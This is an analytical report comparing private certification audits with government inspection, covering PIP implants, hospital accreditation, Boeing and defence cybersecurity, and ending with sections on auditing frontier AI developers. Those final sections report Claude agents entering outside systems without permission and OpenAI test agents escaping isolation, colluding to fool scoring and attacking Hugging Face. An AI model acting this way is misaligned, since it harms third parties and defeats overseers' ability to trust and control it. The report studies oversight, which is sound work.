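- In February 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, as DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports.
- In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence but cancelled the damages. The appeal court had held the certifier responsible for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The case went to another court in Lyon.
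- In January 2024, a court awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). The company's lawyer recommended an appeal.
- In Germany, courts rejected the claims in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023).

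Liability can produce penalties too large for a private scheme to impose. At €3,000 each, 13,000 women would receive €39 million. But the money comes late, if at all. The first appeal ruling against TÜV Rheinland came more than 16 years after the audit at which its staff should have noticed the missing purchases. An auditor deciding whether to check a client's accounts more closely is unlikely to think much about damages that are so many years away, that an insurer may pay, and that a court in another country might not have awarded.

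### How the EU tightened supervision, and may loosen it

Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP scandal heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device rules. The EU's 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once a year and to visit unannounced at least once every five years, when they test a sample or check how it was made. It also tightened oversight of the notified bodies. Experts from the European Commission and other member states join the national authority in assessing them, so an authority that is friendly to its own certifiers no longer decides alone. The national authority then monitors the notified bodies every year and periodically repeats the full assessment.

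In December 2025, the Commission proposed to relax some of this. Notified bodies would carry out fewer surveillance audits and more remote ones, and would make unannounced visits only "for-cause", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Certificates now last up to five years, but under the proposal most would have no expiry date, though periodic reviews would continue, according to an explanatory note by UK government officials. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports complaints that some of the current sampling creates work without obvious safety gains. The proposal would also fund stronger oversight of notified bodies, according to a summary from the European Parliament.

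Fewer routine checks on manufacturers may be a fair exchange for better checks on certifiers. The limit on unannounced visits is harder to defend. PIP hid its gel only when it expected auditors, so a surprise visit would probably have found it. A visit for cause requires someone to notice a problem first, and PIP's auditors noticed none for more than five years. The Commission could keep a small number of random visits for the highest-risk devices and still remove most of the burden.

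### Kosher certification

Kosher certification in the United States shows how certifiers can monitor one another without a regulator or an accreditation body in charge. Food is kosher if its ingredients and preparation follow Jewish dietary law, which shoppers can't tell by looking. Timothy Lytton's book *Kosher* (2013) describes how the trade became trusted. In the early twentieth century, kosher meat was known for fraud, price-fixing and even murder, and slaughterhouses and butchers often paid their kosher supervisors directly. By the time Lytton wrote, more than 300 private agencies certified food for over 12 million American consumers, only about 8 percent of whom were religious Jews.

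Manufacturers still pay the agencies, as in most other schemes, but the agencies depend on one another's work. A biscuit may contain an oil, a flavouring and an emulsifier from three factories, each certified by a different agency. If one agency carelessly certifies an emulsifier that isn't kosher, the biscuit isn't kosher either, and the agency whose symbol is on the packet has misled its own customers. That agency therefore has a selfish reason to find out how the others work, warn them about mistakes and refuse ingredients certified by agencies it doesn't trust. A lenient agency may please the emulsifier factory, but its certificate is little use to the factory if the biscuit maker's agency won't accept it.

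ISO 9001 has nothing quite like this. If a pump maker buys valves from a badly audited factory, the pump maker's certification body doesn't normally lose anything. A scheme owner could create a similar dependence by holding each certification body responsible for the certificates it accepts from others, at least for parts that affect safety.

It also helps that observant Jews care a great deal whether a kosher label is true, and that news of a mistake spreads quickly through their communities. Few buyers of valves or carbon credits care as much whether a certificate is accurate. Many of the people who run the kosher agencies share their customers' religious commitment. But large agencies could abuse their position by refusing a smaller rival's certificates to keep it out of the market.

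Lytton's evidence comes largely from history and interviews rather than re-audits, so it is better for explaining why agencies have reason to be careful than for measuring how often they are wrong. Agencies' checks on each other are also weaker at the end of the chain, where no other agency relies on the product. In 2006, for example, customers in Monsey, New York, learned that a trusted local butcher had been selling ordinary chicken as kosher.

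## Private audits compared with government inspection

A state that has to watch private auditors this closely could send its own inspectors to the firm instead. In the PIP case, government inspectors found the fraud that the private certifier had missed. But Gujarat turned to private audits because government inspection seemed to be failing there, so inspectors aren't effective just because they work for the government.

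### Powers and limits

| | Private audit | Government inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The firm usually chooses the auditor | The agency decides who comes, and the firm can't replace them |
| Funding | The firm pays, so the number of audits can grow with demand | Taxes or a levy pay, and legislators can cut the budget |
| Right of entry | Comes from a contract, and a firm that refuses risks only its certificate | Comes from the law, and inspectors can usually get a warrant if a firm refuses |
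| Power to compel evidence | None beyond the contract, so banks, suppliers and former employees can decline to help | Many agencies can demand documents and testimony, and lying to them can be a crime |
| Sanctions | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of the certificate | Fines, closure and prosecution, though agencies may use them sparingly |
| Expertise | Can match industry salaries and hire specialists | Often pays less, but sees firms that would never volunteer for an audit |
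| Coverage | Firms that want or need a certificate | Every firm the law covers, though some wait years for a visit |
| Speed | Can add auditors quickly, but visits follow a fixed cycle | Can close a dangerous site at once, but takes a long time to get new posts funded |
| Secrecy | The report usually stays with the firm and the certification body | The public can often read the report or request it |
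| Accountability to the public | Outsiders have no vote and seldom a contract | Courts, elections and legislatures can all call the agency to account |

These are typical arrangements, and a law can change them, for example by making private auditors' reports public.

McAllister points out that governments have long adopted privately written standards but rarely let private firms enforce the law. One reason is that deciding whether a firm complies often takes a lot of judgement. Another is that agencies learn from inspections how well the rules work. An agency that stops inspecting may eventually know too little to supervise the auditors who replaced its inspectors. It also learns less about each firm if the auditor reports only whether the firm complies. Many US states even let companies keep the results of voluntary environmental audits secret, as long as they correct any violations promptly.

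The main argument for private auditors is that they save agencies money and staff. An agency can supervise a few dozen audit firms more easily than thousands of factories. Requiring factories to hire auditors also shifts the cost to them more reliably than charging them for government inspections. McAllister notes that industries tend to oppose higher regulatory fees, and some agencies prefer stable funding from general taxes.

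### Random safety inspections in California

California's workplace safety regulator chose some firms in high-injury industries for inspection at random, which let researchers measure the effect of inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator had not inspected, each in the same industry and region as its match. The study compared how injuries changed in the two groups from 1996 to 2006, so lasting differences between the firms can't explain the reported reduction in injuries.

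After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5 percent relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no effect on jobs, sales, credit ratings or a firm's chance of staying in business, although a sample of this size could miss small effects.

The US Department of Labor reviewed the study, in a review with the same title, and rated its evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they had to build their own comparison group, which may include firms that the regulator selected but never visited. However, injuries followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely.

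Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. This estimate is much less certain than the fall in injuries because it extrapolates far beyond the 409 single-site firms studied in one state.

The study is good evidence that inspectors with legal powers can reduce harm. It can't show whether they do so better than private auditors, because it had no third group of firms visited by private auditors. The injury figures for California firms with ISO 9001 don't answer this either, because ISO 9001 is a standard for quality, not safety.

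### Extra pollution inspections in Gujarat

More inspections don't always achieve much. The researchers who tested the new way of paying auditors in Gujarat also ran an experiment on the state's own inspectors, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). According to a summary by the research network J-PAL, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants for extra inspections. Each of the 481 was to get a visit in the first quarter of the year and then had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, an average of about three visits a year. The regulator couldn't choose which plants got the extra visits.

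The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance improved only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator had planned itself. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. An inspection chosen by the regulator cut pollution an estimated three times as much as one assigned at random, based on an economic model fitted to the experiment. This estimate is less direct than the finding that the extra visits did little.

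Random inspections may have worked better in California than in Gujarat partly because Gujarat's regulator mostly punished extreme polluters. A visit that found a moderate violation therefore gave the plant little reason to change. Random visits might have achieved more if the regulator could have fined ordinary violators.

Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's choices were good on average, but that it had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest private audits could supply some of the missing information. An agency could use them to decide where to send its inspectors, while choosing some visits at random to find out what the audits miss.

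### Hospitals under private and state inspection

US hospitals allow a direct comparison because they can choose between private and government checks. A hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, can get accreditation from an approved private organisation or have a state agency inspect it. Accreditation here means approval of the hospital itself, which other industries would call certification. About 82 percent of Medicare hospitals had private accreditation in 2021, most of them from The Joint Commission.

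*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. The study used 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 common illnesses and six operations, and adjusted for patients' age and other illnesses and for hospitals' size, location and teaching status.

| | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
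|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, illnesses | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, illnesses | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in readmissions for illnesses and in patients' ratings were statistically significant by the researchers' thresholds. The researchers concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality.

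The surgeon Pellegrini defended accreditation in an American College of Surgeons column, *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019). He argued that the two groups of hospitals were too different to compare. The accredited group included 216 major teaching hospitals, while the state group had none. Large hospitals treat the sickest patients, and the billing data didn't show how ill patients were when they arrived. Small hospitals also rarely perform four of the six operations, so the surgical result depended almost entirely on hip replacements. He added that if the gap in deaths from illness applied to all of the more than 3 million patients, hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission would have 12,000 fewer deaths.

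Pellegrini's criticism of the comparison is reasonable, but it also undermines his figure of 12,000. If the hospitals are too different to compare, he can't attribute the gap in deaths to accreditation. Large hospitals may treat sicker patients, which would hide a benefit of accreditation, but they may also have more money and specialists, which would make accreditation look beneficial even if it wasn't.

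The wider research is more favourable to accreditation. Pellegrini cites a review by The Joint Commission, which sells accreditation, in which 135 of 170 studies favoured accreditation or certification. A separate review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covers 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. Several of these studies found fewer deaths at hospitals that met the standards well than at hospitals that met them badly. This suggests the standards measure something useful, but it doesn't show whether a private body or a state should do the checking.

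### What state inspectors found after the accreditors

The federal agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), used to test accreditors by re-auditing their work. A state team inspected a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives the last results from this method:

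| Fiscal year | Hospitals re-inspected | Hospitals where the state found a serious deficiency | Hospitals where the accreditor had missed at least one of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 |
| 2020 (to 4 March) | 40 | 19 | 18 |

CMS reports a 2019 disparity rate of 42 percent, meaning 42 of the 99 hospitals. Accreditors missed something in 42 of the 48 hospitals where the state found a serious problem, or 88 percent. The failures went beyond buildings and fire safety. That year, The Joint Commission missed serious health and safety problems at 31 percent of the hospitals in its sample.

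The figures are worrying but probably overstate how poorly the accreditors performed. If the state finds five serious deficiencies and the accreditor reported four of them, CMS counts the whole survey as a miss. In 2020, CMS counted the surveys of all five psychiatric hospitals in the sample as misses, although The Joint Commission had reported some of the same problems as the state at each hospital. A hospital can also get worse in 60 days. CMS warns that a high miss rate doesn't necessarily mean an accreditor did poor work.

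A bigger problem is that the method treats the state's findings as correct. Two state teams might also disagree about the same hospital, and accreditors may have found serious problems that the state missed. To measure this, CMS could have had a second state team re-inspect some hospitals and counted the serious problems that only the accreditor found. The 42 percent is good evidence that a single accreditation survey is unreliable, but without those figures it is weak evidence that state inspectors are better.

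Accreditors also rarely denied accreditation. In the 2021 fiscal year they reported 1,186 surveys of general hospitals and 21 denials. CMS found that they sometimes graded a deficiency as less serious than their own notes justified, which could keep denials artificially low.

CMS suspended the re-inspections during the pandemic and has switched to having officials accompany the accreditor's team and score its work. This spares hospitals a second inspection and shows whether the team is competent. But it has the same weakness as any witnessed audit, and it leaves CMS without independent findings to compare with the accreditor's.

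Some accreditors also sell consulting, including practice inspections, to the hospitals they accredit. CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a final rule that takes effect in June 2027, addresses such conflicts. The 2024 proposal included a ban on selling this consulting to a hospital in the 12 months before its next scheduled inspection. Accreditors and their customers had earlier told CMS that the advice made care safer and that accreditors kept the two businesses separate. The advice may well make care safer, but a hospital can buy it from a consultant who has no say over its accreditation.

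State inspection agencies also have serious problems. Complaints against hospitals rose by 79 percent between 2019 and 2024, to more than 14,500, while the agencies' funding stayed the same, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Complaints against hospitals grow 79% in 5 years*. Only four states met all the federal standards for this work in 2024. If CMS abolished private accreditation, these agencies would have to take on more than 3,000 extra hospitals.

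### Approved product laboratories

Medicare's system has a private body judge a whole organisation, but private checkers have a narrower job when the state only asks them to test a product. Under a 2008 US law, for example, a toy maker must send samples to a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted. The laboratory measures properties such as lead content, and the toy maker or importer then certifies that the toy complies. The commission can still set limits, drop a laboratory from its list, stop shipments at the border and seek recalls.

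This division of work suits private checkers because the laboratory applies a fixed test with a numerical limit, and a government chemist can buy the same toy and repeat the test. The main weakness is that the factory may send the laboratory a better toy than the ones it sells.

The Energy Star label for efficient appliances shows the risk of certifying products without outside testing. In 2010, government investigators applied for the label with 20 invented products and got it for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme had mostly relied on manufacturers' own claims. After the investigation, it began to require tests by approved laboratories and a review by an outside certification body.

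### Delegated aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. Since 2009, Boeing has managed its own unit of them under FAA supervision. These employees represent the government while working for Boeing, so their review is a first-party check with legal force.

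The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, relying on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know this. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

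Investigators disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. A committee appointed by the transport department concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound. That September, investigators for a House of Representatives committee concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. The House investigators' view fits this case better, because the FAA couldn't properly review a change that its own staff didn't fully understand. But the FAA couldn't necessarily do all the work itself, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the FAA would have needed many more specialists to replace them.

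Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do the delegated work, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must review certain critical design features before it can delegate them. The FAA had already taken over the final approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it began sharing this work with Boeing again, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

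### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification

The US Defense Department has moved from trusting its suppliers to having outsiders check them. Since the end of 2017, companies that handle its sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements, but at first they only had to declare that they did.

One of them, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. (Scores can be negative because a company loses up to five points for each requirement it doesn't meet.) The company corrected its score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

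The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) divides the checking by how sensitive the information is:

| Level | Information | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic information about a contract | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | The company or a private assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Information in the most sensitive programmes | Government assessors, every three years, after a private assessor has checked level 2 |

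At levels 2 and 3, a senior company official must also confirm every year that the company still complies. A false statement can lead to a lawsuit for defrauding the government, a much heavier sanction than losing a certificate.

The department began to put CMMC into new contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mostly with self-assessment. It scheduled the second phase for 10 November 2026, when new contracts involving sensitive information would generally start to require a certificate from a private assessor. Level 3 follows a year later, and the requirements are due to reach all relevant contracts in November 2028. As of late 2026, the scheme is only starting to rely on outside assessors, so it is too early to know whether they make suppliers more secure.

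The department estimated that about 77,000 companies would eventually need a private assessment. With 100 assessment firms, each would have to do more than 250 a year, so there can be a shortage of private assessors too. The supplier chooses and pays its assessor, though the rules bar assessors from checking a company they helped prepare in the previous three years. The department can still assess a supplier itself, and its result overrides the private one. If it does this often, and chooses some suppliers at random, it will have its own programme of re-audits.

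### McAllister's conditions for using private auditors

McAllister studied eight US federal programmes that rely on private checkers, covering products from imported food to medical devices, and interviewed 20 agency staff and other experts. Her recommendations formed the basis of official advice that the Administrative Conference of the United States, which helps agencies improve their procedures, adopted in 2012. Before an agency sets up a programme, she wants it to:

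- Consider whether the standard and the regulated firms are suitable. A limit on lead in paint is easier to hand over than a rule that firms must take "reasonable care".
- Compare private auditors with the alternatives, including more inspectors.
- Check that firms have a reason to take part, if the programme is optional.

If the agency goes ahead with private auditing, it should match the strictness of the programme to the harm a violation could cause, and use existing standards and accreditation where it can. It also has to give itself and the public proper access to information, and commit to overseeing the auditors. McAllister also says in her earlier article that the agency should make and enforce rules on who can be an auditor, how firms choose one and how the auditor does the work.

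Medicare's hospital scheme only partly meets these conditions. CMS approves accreditors for up to six years at a time and publishes how often they miss serious problems. But federal law generally prevents it from publishing accreditors' reports on individual hospitals, although patients can read state inspectors' reports. Until 2020, CMS also scored accreditors on measures such as whether they sent in letters on time. It dropped these scores after recognising that they didn't measure how well accreditors inspected hospitals.

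Oversight is probably the hardest condition to keep. An agency often turns to private auditors because it lacks staff, and the same shortage makes it harder to supervise them. McAllister also warns that supervising auditors takes different skills from inspecting factories, so an agency can't simply reassign its inspectors to the job.

### When each arrangement is preferable

Government inspection is preferable when a failure could kill people who never agreed to the risk, or when a firm is likely to hide evidence that only a legal order can obtain. It also makes sense when applying the rules takes a lot of judgement, because the public can challenge a government's judgement in court or at an election. But it needs a state that can pay competent inspectors and protect them from bribery and political pressure.

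Private audits alone are reasonable when the requirements are clear, mistakes are soon discovered and buyers care about those mistakes. They may also be the only practical option abroad, where a government has no right to enter a supplier's factory but a large customer can insist on an audit.

Combining private audits with government inspection often works better than using either alone, if the state does enough of the work itself. Suppose a country has 2,000 valve factories and 20 inspectors who can each make 25 visits a year. On their own, the inspectors can visit each factory once every four years. If private auditors visit every factory each year, the inspectors can use 300 of their 500 visits to re-audit 15 percent of the auditors' work and the other 200 to visit factories that seem dangerous based on audits or complaints. The factories get four times as many routine visits, and auditors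 who lie have a real chance of getting caught. If the state then cuts the inspectors to save money, it loses both the re-audits and the threat of a fine.

Delegating inspection to the firm's own staff is hardest to justify, but may be unavoidable when almost nobody else understands the technology. In that case, the state should have its own specialists inspect the newest and most dangerous parts, and require the firm to tell them about every significant change to those parts.

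## Auditing a frontier AI developer

As at Boeing, the people who know most about a frontier AI model work for the company that makes it, so an outside auditor depends on them for most of the evidence. The value of an audit depends on what the company hands over and how much of it the auditor can check independently.

### What there is to check

A typical safety framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It says how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will add if a model does too well. Whether the company keeps to this is one of five things an auditor can check:

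| Question | Documents | Staff interviews | Logs and records | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company follow its safety framework? | The framework and the minutes of release decisions | Ask testers whether anyone overruled them | Dates of tests, approvals and first use | Little |
| Are its risk assessments sound? | The full assessment, with nothing blacked out | Ask the writers which claim they trust least | Incidents that the assessment left out | Enough for the auditor to try other tests |
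| Can others reproduce its tests? | Exact prompts, settings and scoring rules | Ask what the testers tried and dropped | Raw results of every run | The same version of the model, with the same safeguards on or off |
| Are the model files secure? | A list of every copy and who can open it | Ask engineers which rules they skip when in a hurry | Access logs and results of practice break-ins | None |
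| How do staff use models inside the company? | Rules on what a model may do unsupervised | Ask what permissions people really grant | Records of the models' actions, and alerts | A way to test the company's monitoring with planted examples |

An auditor can often check compliance with a developer's framework by comparing dates. Suppose the framework requires tests before staff start using a model. If the usage logs begin on 3 March and the test report is from 10 March, the company broke its own rule, even if the model turned out to be harmless. Judging a risk assessment is much harder, because the auditor has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim about a disaster that has never happened.

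A developer's internal use of its models matters because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. Staff increasingly let models work as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An audit that covered only released products would miss an agent that tampers with the company's own systems.

Companies don't always know what their own logs contain. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did and how it reasoned). It found three incidents in which Claude had got into outside organisations' systems without permission during security tests that had been connected to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff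 noticed the missing transcripts only while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

METR's request for transcripts therefore exposed a gap before METR had drawn any conclusions. But Anthropic ran the larger search itself, using its own model to read the logs. An auditor could measure how much such a search misses by planting 50 invented incidents in the logs and counting how many it finds.

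### The four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for such audits. It defines "frontier AI auditing" as a rigorous check in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

Proponents want audits to cover misuse by customers or attackers, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole. Depending on the audit, auditors could need access to a model's internals, its training, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. To protect secrets, the company could let only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality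 agreement.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which say how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | How the auditors work | What a reader can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mainly examine a particular system | The claims about that system hold up if the company was honest and left nothing important out | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
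| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine company-wide risks | The company's practices also stand up to scrutiny, though a determined deception could still succeed | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | They take still less for granted and look across the company's systems and processes | Few important conclusions depend on trusting the company | Not yet feasible |
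| AAL-4 | They can rule out deception serious enough to matter | The conclusions hold even if the company tried to mislead the auditors | Not yet feasible |

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, some of its evidence depended on OpenAI's word, namely the company's answers to an "assurance checklist." METR writes in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that these answers made it more confident that its test results weren't misleading. The answers are useful because a false one could embarrass OpenAI later, but METR couldn't confirm all of them just by testing the model.

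The levels describe how thorough an audit is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude from an AAL-2 audit that a developer's security is terrible. If companies advertise their level, buyers will probably misread it as a safety rating, as they misread "ISO 9001" on a box of valves as a certification of the valves.

Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that carry out assessments or sell testing or insurance, so they would benefit from demand for audits. That is a reason to scrutinise the case for audits in general, but less of a reason to doubt the levels, which mostly show how little an ordinary audit can prove.

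### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has a more modest role in mind for outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for them:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. An assessor can repeat a test, ask whether it measures what it should, or examine the reasoning from the results to the decision.
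- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claim by different methods, including attempts to get around the safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or extra hands.

If the assessor works under the developer's control, the last of these is only a first-party check.

The forum's report does not cover wider auditing or compliance with regulations. It has developers bring in assessors at the times and depths the developers find most useful. Under this approach, a biologist might confirm that a model gives little help with weapons but never learn that engineers had let the same model change the company's code without review.

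Even confirming a test result can be difficult. The forum notes that an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, that secrecy can prevent exact replication, and that models don't give the same answer every time. Suppose a developer must add extra safeguards when its model solves 50 percent of a type of task, and it reports 46 out of 100. If the model's true rate is 46 percent, a second team using 100 similar tasks still has about a 24 percent chance of getting 50 or more, so a disagreement like that wouldn't show that the developer cheated. With 1,000 tasks, the chance of reaching 50 percent falls below 1 percent.

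In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its safety framework and report to the company and, in some form, to outsiders. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and give outsiders some assurance, but warn of leaks, costs and damage to the company's reputation. They describe minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of each design choice, such as what the reviewer sees and what the public learns.

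A compliance review is the easiest of these checks to start with, because the company has already written the requirements. Its main weakness, as with SOC 2 reports, is that the company may have set itself easy requirements, so the reviewer should report vague promises as well as broken ones.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work for Anthropic shows how a real review differs from the ideal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a long assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. One part deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

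Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, and describe their work as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report, so they were judging Anthropic's account of its evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or block it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

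Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. A developer that plans to build more capable models can't rely on this reason for long.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. That makes the favourable conclusion much weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a reader initially sees a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and the methods never raise a false alarm. A reassuring result lowers the reader's estimate to about 1 percent if the methods would detect a high risk 95 percent of the time, but only to 11 percent if they would detect it half the time.

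The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review corrected the public report's overly reassuring impression without revealing the examples, which is a good argument for letting an outsider read the full version.

Two further METR publications, both from 5 November, were based on much more access and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

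The public can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep other developers from using that evidence to move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

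One difference between the public and private versions did become known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It said the true figure could plausibly be higher, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

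The October review had no redactions, but it was based on far less access. With deeper access, METR could reach better-informed conclusions, but readers had to take more of them on trust. Readers of such a review need to know what the evaluator saw and what the company removed.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October, too late to affect the first review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR's team access like an employee's. The company's other evaluators are SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Before the announcement, Anthropic had signed an accord at the White House in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

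Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its right to block publication, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but no one can be sure until METR reports on how the arrangement works in practice.

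Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and isn't independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

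The criticism about authority is correct. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever its contract allows, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The criticism about independence is harder to assess. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic several times, so friendships don't seem to have silenced it, but outsiders can't see what it chose to leave out. A scheme could at least bar evaluators from work on a company where they have close personal ties. Six people could examine a few questions well, but they couldn't monitor everything a large AI company does.

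### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what an outsider can learn after an incident. OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through a given flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They began working together to fool the scoring system, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for clues about how the scoring worked.

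METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them more data and invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They ended up with over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which was far too much to read. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

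OpenAI set the period that the inquiry covered. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. A reader can therefore learn a lot about how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. OpenAI could also redact non-public information and limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote word for word. The investigators could say where important redactions occurred, and they report that OpenAI was very forthcoming.

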